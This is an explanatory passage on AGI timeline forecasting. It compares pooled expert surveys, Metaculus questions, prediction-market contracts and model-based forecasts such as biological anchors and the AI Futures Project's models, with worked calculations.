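$$\bar F(t) = \operatorname{median}\{F_1(t), \dots, F_n(t)\}.$$

Unlike the mean, the median gives the same curve whether one takes it over probabilities or over years. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves it under certain conditions. Conditions are needed because two people have no middle answer. If one is certain of 2030 and the other of 2060, averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of arrival by any year from 2030 until 2060, while averaging their years gives certainty of 2045. If a third person is certain of 2050, the median is 2050 either way.

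In that example, the median is 2050 whether the latest forecast for AGI is 2060 or 2600. Howerton and colleagues describe the median as the most extreme form of trimming, since it discards every value except the central one. This protects the result from careless answers, but it also removes well-founded minority views.

### The reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski's preferred version combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, uses the flexible curves and takes the median.

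| Analysis of the 2023 data | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% year for FAOL. Adamczewski's recalculation gives 2110.)

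The 50% year of 2073 lies between the two earlier ones, as one would expect from a mixture, but the 80% year of 2103 is earlier than for either question alone because the pooled curve is a median. If a fifth of respondents give FAOL almost no chance, the mean can't rise much above 80%. Even for the year 2500, when most of the FAOL curves are close to 100%, a sizeable minority of low ones holds the mean down. That minority doesn't affect the median much once more than half of the curves are high. For early years, the few people who think automation is imminent raise the mean but have little effect on the median. The median curve therefore starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, which makes the pooled forecast look more confident.

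Adamczewski rates how sure he is that each of his changes is an improvement.

| Change | Effect | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the range of individual curves | High, on what readers understand | Very high |
| Flexible curves instead of gamma | Minimal, on the numbers | High |
| Combining HLMI and FAOL | High, on what readers understand | Moderate |
| Median instead of mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |

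He chose the median only because it gives the same answer in both directions, and he also considers the mean of probabilities reasonable. Much of the change from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers, and the shape of the new curve depends on the choice he trusts least, so it would be a mistake to quote 2073 as the corrected version of 2047.

Adamczewski argues for combining the two questions partly because of how people use the results. Of the first twenty articles he found citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date. Publishing the dates separately was meant to show readers how much the wording matters, but most of these articles gave only one. He also notes that Grace and colleagues already combine people asked for years with people asked for probabilities, although those groups disagree too.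 Because 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

The case holds if HLMI and FAOL describe the same event. If the two groups of respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either, so "moderate" confidence seems about right.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

If a group's average probability of human-level AI by 2080 is 50%, its members may all be unsure, or they may be nearly certain but disagree with each other. A hundred people who all say 50% have the same average as a group in which fifty say 1% and fifty say 99%.

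The FAOL answers resemble the second group. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near one. A pooled curve that passes through the middle in those years represents hardly anyone's view. The HLMI answers also varied widely but never split so sharply.

Taking the median doesn't solve this and can make it worse. If 51 people give FAOL a 95% chance by 2100 and 49 give it 5%, the median is 95%. If two people switch from 95% to 5%, the median drops to 5%, while the mean moves only from 50.9% to 49.1%. The median works best when most answers cluster together with a few outliers, and is least useful when opinion splits into two camps of similar size.

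The shaded band around Grace and colleagues' average curve is a 95% confidence interval. It shows how much the average might have differed if they had surveyed other researchers of the same kind. Readers can also mistake it for the range of opinion, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart. The confidence interval gets narrower as the sample grows, so four times as many respondents would roughly halve its width even if they disagreed as much as before. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean opinions were converging.

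Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, when his pooled curve reaches 20%, that half runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by then and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103 the range is 25% to 100%. Some of this spread arises because respondents answered differently worded questions, and Adamczewski grants that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

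The respondents seem to underestimate the spread of their answers. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

A good summary should give at least two points on the pooled curve and the range of individual views at each. Adamczewski's full version reports a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, with the range for the middle half of respondents at each point. He attributes the pooled figures to "the median expert" but admits this is a simplification, because nobody was asked about 2048 or 2103. The median respondent may also be a different person for different years, so the median curve need not match any one person's.

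If he had room for only one sentence, he would keep both years with their probabilities. His shortest version says that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, but this leaves out something important, the pooled curve's 40% chance that the date falls outside those years. Any version should also name the question, the year of the survey and the method of pooling. Portfolio named the questions and the survey date when it reported the 2024 results, but it gave only the 50% years. Those years would be the same whether the researchers behind each one broadly agreed or were sharply divided.

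## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets, 2015 to 2026

AI Impacts surveys researchers only occasionally, but forecasting platforms collect forecasts continuously. Users of Metaculus, a website launched in 2015, forecast the answers to questions with written rules for settling them, and can revise their forecasts at any time. On prediction markets, people bet on the answers instead. Both kinds of platform produce a current numerical forecast that anyone can look up.

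### How Metaculus turns a date into a number

Most of the quoted figures come from two Metaculus questions. The user Anthony opened the first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The second, about a "general" AI system, followed in August. Both accept dates up to the end of the 22nd century.

Users set the centre and width of a probability curve over the permitted dates, and they can combine several curves if they think AI will come either soon or late. The time axis gives more room to the near future than to distant decades, much like the EA Forum's line of 21 positions. Any probability that a user leaves beyond the last date counts as "later", which also includes "never".

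The site keeps each user's latest curve and averages the probabilities at each date, as Grace and colleagues do, except that newer forecasts get more weight. Under its published rule, if the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the weight of the $n$th is

$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight. The most recent forecasters therefore largely determine the combined forecast, even though the page may show "1.8k forecasters".

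In mid-2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance of such a system by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with 1.4% for dates after 2199. The tails of these curves deserve little trust, since at about the same time the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) still showed a 0.1% chance that the system had been announced before March 2020.

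### What each question requires

| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a chatbot contest that has since ended | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on a Winograd schema test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Score 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU) |
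| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware |

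One "unified" system has to meet all the conditions in its column. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out four specialised programs sharing a single menu. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* notes that the weaker set consists of tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily complete. The general set only has to be something "at least some humans" can complete, according to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

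80,000 Hours objects that the general question is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities. An AI that met Mollick's definition, which covers only work on a computer, would fail if it couldn't build the model car. 80,000 Hours also considers the question too lax, since it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific ideas. A system could chat for two hours, pass the exams and assemble the model, yet still be unable to do most remote jobs.

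The weaker question has a similar problem with its SAT condition. A model trained on much of the public web probably had more than ten SAT exams in its training data, so it could get every answer right and still break the rule. People also disagree about which condition is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the betting site Manifold, one trader bet no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" rule.

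The general question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets the conditions, when a system's developers credibly state that it can meet them, or when a majority of a three-person committee (the question's author and two AI experts) decides that one does. The answer is the date the developers first publicly described the system. If the committee decides in 2028, the answer could therefore be a date in 2026, so the event may have happened even if the question is still open.

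Metaculus has also renamed the weaker question. The question's old web address, preserved with a copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, contains the phrase "the first artificial general intelligence system", and early versions of the rules used the same term. The new title is more accurate, but articles written before the change may report the weaker question's date as a forecast of AGI.

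### From fifty years to seven

In 2020, the median forecast for the general question was about 50 years away. 80,000 Hours reports that by February 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, which put the median about seven years away.

The median forecast fell sharply around two clusters of releases. Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single system that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, appeared in April and May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. These systems plausibly changed forecasters' minds, but the only evidence is that the dates coincide.

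Since early 2025 the medians have mostly moved later. The dates in the first column are approximate for the first two rows.

| When | Weakly general, 50% by | General, 25% by | General, 50% by | General, 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
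| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | | September 2032 | |

The spring 2026 figures come from copies of the two pages saved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The copy of the general question dates from 15 March, and both questions were still open that spring. The figures predate Huang and Brockman's claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

In every row, the weaker question's median is about two years after the forecast date. The exponential forecaster who says "twenty years" in each decade shows the same pattern on a longer scale. The crowd may have learned little in those 18 months that bears on the four conditions. Forecasters may also be waiting for somebody to run the tests. A company with a strong new model has little commercial reason to test it on a 1984 video game under these exact rules, so a qualifying demonstration could come well after a model is able to pass.

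The group of forecasters also changed during this period. Saved copies of the general question's page show 1,421 forecasters in one copy, 1,499 in early 2025 and 1,741 by the middle of that year. Between the last two copies, the median moved from 2030 to 2032. If none of the first 1,499 people had revised their forecasts, the 242 newcomers would have held about 95% of the weight. Many of the earlier forecasters must have revised, so the newcomers had less weight than that, but the shift need not mean that anyone changed their mind. Changes between the AI Impacts surveys may likewise reflect a change in who responded.

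### Prices as probabilities

Manifold uses play money. Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, use real money. HR News' *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) explains that in the standard contract, "Yes" pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and that people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

The reading makes sense because of what traders stand to gain. Someone who thinks the probability is $p$ and buys "Yes" at price $c$ expects a profit of

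$$p(1-c) - (1-p)c = p - c.$$

Traders in a prediction market gain by buying when the price is below their own probability estimate and selling when it is above. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so a trader with $10,000 at stake influences it far more than one with $10. On Metaculus, a forecaster's wealth makes no difference.

A single contract gives one point on the cumulative curve, and several contracts with different deadlines give a ladder of points. Kalshi has one on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from a cryptocurrency wallet that lists Kalshi's contracts, showed these prices in spring 2026:

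| Deadline | Price | Added since the previous deadline | Chance in that period if no announcement came earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 15 points | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 11 points | 13% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 18 points | 24%, or about 13% a year |

The series of markets ends before the cumulative probability reaches 50%, so it has no median date. If the chance stayed at 13% a year, the cumulative probability would pass 50% in late 2030.

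Traders have a reason to correct prices when a later deadline costs less than an earlier one. Suppose "before 2027" cost 26 cents and "before 2028" only 24. A trader could buy "Yes" on the later deadline for 24 cents and "No" on the earlier one for 74. The pair would cost 98 cents and pay at least $1, and such purchases would push the two prices back into order. Metaculus doesn't need traders to make this correction, because each user draws a single continuous probability curve across all dates.

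Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general question shows "2036.38 expected", compared with September 2032 on Metaculus. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Manifold's expected year is a mean and the Metaculus figure is a median. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders.

### What pulls a price away from the probability

A fee lets small errors survive. If trading costs two cents per contract, nobody profits from correcting a price that is one cent off.

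Interest matters more for distant deadlines. Take a contract on AGI that expires in four and a half years, at a time when a savings account pays 4% a year. A trader who is certain that the event won't happen can buy "No" and collect $1 at the end. But that dollar is worth only

$$\frac{1}{1.04^{4.5}} \approx 0.84$$

dollars today, so the trader won't pay more than 84 cents for it. A few enthusiasts can then hold "Yes" at 16 cents, and nobody who is sure they are wrong would earn more by betting against them than by leaving the money in the bank. On a contract with seven months to run, the same effect is worth about two cents. Kalshi has paid interest on money tied up in open positions, which weakens it.

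Trading was thin on Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce that it had achieved AGI before 2027. By June 2026 the contract had drawn 504 traders and $78,000 in bets, with only $71 paid in fees, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. About $9,000 was available to trade against, so one person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price noticeably. By comparison, bets on which model OpenAI would release next had reached nearly $10 million in a single week, according to The Information, a technology news site.

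### "OpenAI announces AGI"

The Polymarket contract also shows how unclear rules affect a price. It pays if OpenAI or its "official representative" announces that the company has created AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) recorded a price of 12% on 3 June and gave the rules a C for clarity. The rules name official information from OpenAI as the main source and add "a consensus of credible reporting", but don't specify which prevails if the two conflict. If someone disputes the outcome, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it.

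Three months later, Brockman's remarks tested the wording. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reports that at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he said "Welcome to the AGI era" and "For me personally, I do think we're there". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports his guess that people will later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model".

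A trader holding "Yes" could argue that the president of a company is an official representative and that he said AGI was here. A trader holding "No" could answer that "for me personally" marks a private opinion and that "might be" is not an announcement. That trader could also cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days earlier, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. The remarks evidently didn't settle the matter at once. On 7 September, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still referred to what bettors thought OpenAI "will announce before 2027".

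Kalshi wrote tighter rules for its contract on when any company will achieve AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. Read literally, the rules exclude Huang's "AGI has arrived" because it doesn't say that Nvidia built AGI. They exclude "Welcome to the AGI era" for the same reason. Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024) provides for an Outcome Review Committee for hard cases.

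Tighter wording makes the bet easier to settle, but it is still a bet on what a company will say. The probability of an announcement is

$$P(\text{says}) = P(\text{says} \mid \text{AGI})\,P(\text{AGI}) + P(\text{says} \mid \text{no AGI})\,P(\text{no AGI}).$$

Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of existing by the deadline, and OpenAI has a 50% chance of announcing it if it exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then $0.025 + 0.095$, or 12%, the June price on Polymarket. Traders who gave AGI no chance of existing by the deadline, but thought there was a 12% chance that OpenAI would claim it anyway, would have set the same price.

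The chance that OpenAI will claim to have reached AGI also depends on its business arrangements. Until April 2026, its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once it was judged to have reached AGI. The companies then agreed that payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. This removed one financial reason to declare AGI, so well-informed traders should have lowered their estimate of that chance even though AI itself had not changed.

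In June 2026, Kalshi's traders put the chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029 at 64%. In February, Metaculus' forecasters had given the general question only about a 25% chance by 2029. The car-building condition and the four months between the forecasts probably explain part of the difference, but a company can also announce AGI without passing any of Metaculus' tests. TechBullion (2026) missed this distinction when it reported a Kalshi price as a 40% chance of "OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030". The mistake is easy to make because the contract's title refers to when OpenAI will "achieve" AGI, and only the rules mention an announcement.

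### How far to trust these crowds

The best argument for the platforms is their record on other questions. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus' combined forecasts effective for near-term political and economic events. Forecasters on these sites can also update their predictions within hours of a new model's release, and those on real-money markets can lose money on a careless forecast.

Even the short-range record is uneven. HR News describes a study of 645 American primary elections by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group. In races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than Kalshi's prices on the previous day implied. This is a single analysis by a group with a point of view, but the contracts it examined had clearer rules than AGI contracts and one day left to run rather than years.

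Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

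The markets do little to encourage people to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Sport makes up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that questions with distant dates or difficult rules get neglected because sports bets are so lucrative. Kalshi also bars anyone with important non-public information from trading its contract on any company. This is fair to other traders, but it excludes the people inside AI companies who would know most about a coming announcement.

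Crowd forecasts are less independent of surveys and computer models than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They describe the three methods as independent and find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because all three show it. But Metaculus' users and Kalshi's traders can read the AI Impacts surveys, the published models and each other's numbers, and the same product launch can mislead both them and the surveyed researchers. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

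AI systems now trade on prediction markets too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such programs could quickly correct mispriced AGI contracts. But many run on the same few commercial models, so a thousand automated traders may add much less new information than a thousand people would.

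Some economists prefer to look at the bond market, which is far too large for one enthusiast to move. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, people would have less reason to save and more to borrow, which should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, applied this test to Huang's claim and concluded that the market "doesn't care". Bond prices avoid thin trading and disputed wording, but they reflect government borrowing and central bank policy as well as expected growth. An investor who expects AGI in 2030 but its economic effects only in 2045 would also have little reason to trade differently today.

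## Probabilities computed from models, 2020 to 2026

Some forecasters write down assumptions about how AI develops and calculate their probabilities from those assumptions. People who answer surveys or trade on markets can arrive at their probabilities however they like, and they seldom have to explain them. Open Philanthropy published two influential model-based forecasts in 2020 and 2021, and the AI Futures Project has published a series of them since 2025.

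### Years of research as failed trials

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how likely someone should think AGI is if they know only how much effort has gone into AI research since it began in 1956 and that nobody has built AGI. He treated each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each year without success is evidence that the chance is low.

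How fast the estimate falls depends on two inputs. The first-trial probability, $f$, is the chance one would have given AGI in the very first year. The number of virtual successes, $v$, is a count of imaginary successes before the research began, and a higher number makes the estimate fall more slowly. After $n$ failed trials, the chance of success on the next one is

$$\frac{v}{v/f + n}.$$

With $v = 1$, which is close to what Davidson favours, the chance of at least one success in the next $k$ trials is

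$$\frac{k}{1/f + n + k - 1}.$$

Setting $f$ to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a $16/(2+64+15)$, or 20%, chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule assumes an even chance of AGI within the first year, which nobody in 1956 should have accepted. The same assumption implies a 91% chance within the first decade.

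He looked for a better value by considering other technologies, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field was trying to build. This led him to a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100.

| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1% |

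Decades of failure lower the estimated yearly chance of AGI from 1/2 to 1/66 for someone who expected quick success, but hardly change the estimate of someone who started at 1/300. Davidson concludes that the failure so far isn't strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts that chance below about 5% must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

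Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson defined trials as percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computation used to train the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many trials. This raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8% for researchers' work and 15% for computation. He then gave 30% weight to each of the three definitions and 10% to AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted the failure to build AGI so far. The combined probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

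Davidson deliberately left the capabilities of AI systems out of the calculation. He meant the result as a starting point that people would update on other evidence, and by 2026 there was a great deal of it. Without that evidence, the years since 2020 count as six more failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years remain.

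### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and its evolution as guides, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

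The simplest estimate of the computation needed for training is the amount a human brain does from birth through early adulthood. If the brain performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, then in $10^9$ seconds, about 32 years, it performs $10^{24}$. At the other extreme, Cotra put the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution at about $10^{41}$ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training an artificial neural network about as powerful as the brain. Those estimates depend on how much experience the network needs before it can tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

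| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning as efficiently as a growing human | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
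| Evolution | Repeating the computation of evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of the six would be enough. Each anchor is a spread of possible requirements, covering many powers of ten. If $A(t)$ is the largest amount of computation anyone can afford in year $t$, adjusted for better algorithms, and $C_i$ is the requirement under anchor $i$ with weight $w_i$, then

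$$P(\text{transformative AI by } t) = \sum_i w_i \, P\big(C_i \le A(t)\big).$$

Suppose that in some year the affordable amount of computation covers 80% of the spread for the lifetime anchor, 50% for the short-horizon anchor, 20% for the medium-horizon anchor and none for the others. If the first three anchors have weights of 5%, 20% and 30%, the probability for that year is $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 20%. This probability rises over time as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and companies spend more.

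Cotra's curve reached about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. In 2022 she revised her personal forecast to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, partly because progress in AI had made it more plausible that training with quick feedback would be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of the event, having decided that AI able to automate AI research would soon lead to the rest, so part of the shift in her median came from the change in definition.

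### *AI 2027* and its date

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Two accompanying models forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

The simpler model extrapolated the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The other model estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the gaps between those tests and real work.

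One version of the time-horizon model assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, infinitely many doublings take

$$5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.9} = 50 \text{ months},$$

and the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The starting point then matters surprisingly little. An AI that begins with a one-minute horizon instead of a fifteen-minute one reaches tasks of a working month only about six months later, whereas with constant five-month doublings it would be almost twenty months behind. The assumption about acceleration therefore does much of the work that measurements of current AI might seem to do.

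The two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes in the models, and he put AGI in 2031. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. The scenario was faster than either man's median, though 2027 was close to what most of the team considered the most likely year.

Readers understandably took 2027 for the median. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. His median then moved to 2028, but the plot and title stayed the same. The AI Futures Project emphasised its uncertainty in the scenario but concedes that it didn't report the medians prominently. A story also has to put each event on a single date, so even a reader who knows that the date is only the most likely one can't tell from the story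 how likely the event is to happen later.

When the group published a new model at the end of that year, journalists made two mistakes besides comparing the old mode with the new medians. Some treated the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs. Some also used the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median date. Suppose a project has two steps, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. If both steps take their median time of 2 years, the project takes 4 years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take 10 years or more, so the project's median time is 10 years.

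### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models with a single one covering the whole path from today's systems to superintelligence. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones include the superhuman AI researcher, which can also replace the company's human researchers, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines AGI as TED-AI.

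The model tracks effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in software. It uses the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the model, AI helps with research along the way, which makes effective compute grow faster, which in turn makes the AI more helpful. One set of inputs gives only one date, so to get a probability, the forecasters give a range for each input, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The model's median is the month by which half of the runs have reached the Automated Coder.

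The new model forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the old models, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The shift came mostly from changes to the model rather than events in the world. Lifland's median forecast for AGI, for example, moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. It then moved to 2035 in November, based only on the new model's intermediate results.

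Lifland's own forecast still differed from the model's output. He put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its complexity. The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable inputs, while METR's has 8. One of the 33 determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Measurements of past systems can't establish its value, because curves that fit the same few years of data can diverge widely afterwards.

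### Three updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The main evidence was that new systems had continued a fast trend in time horizons. METR had also revised how it measured them, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% success, from three years to one.

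A rough calculation shows how much each change could matter. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate, and that a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. The faster trend does about three-quarters of the work here, and the rest comes from a judgement about what the milestone demands. (The real model's doublings speed up, so its proportions differ.)

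In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways of locating the Automated Coder, since it doubted that any particular time horizon corresponds to one. The first uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities. Forecasters extrapolate this relation and guess how much such a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. The second, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $u$ now, doubles its excess over 1 every $d$ months and must reach $U$, the wait is

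$$d \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20, which give a wait of $5 \log_2 19$, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, using values from the group's discussion and counting the wait from mid-August 2026.

| Inputs | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
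| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Current uplift is the input most worth measuring, but the measurements disagree. The 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study. METR thought the study underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is the geometric mean of what Anthropic's employees reported in April. A survey seven months earlier had found a median of 1.25 among selected heavy users of the company's coding tool, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Kokotajlo's doubling time is longer than these surveys imply, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

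The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo became more confident because the three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same person chose the inputs to all three after years of thinking about the answer. The group acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs.

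### November 2026

The group's most recent update followed a METR report of 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI there was progressing roughly twice as fast as in previous years. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

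Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development down. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

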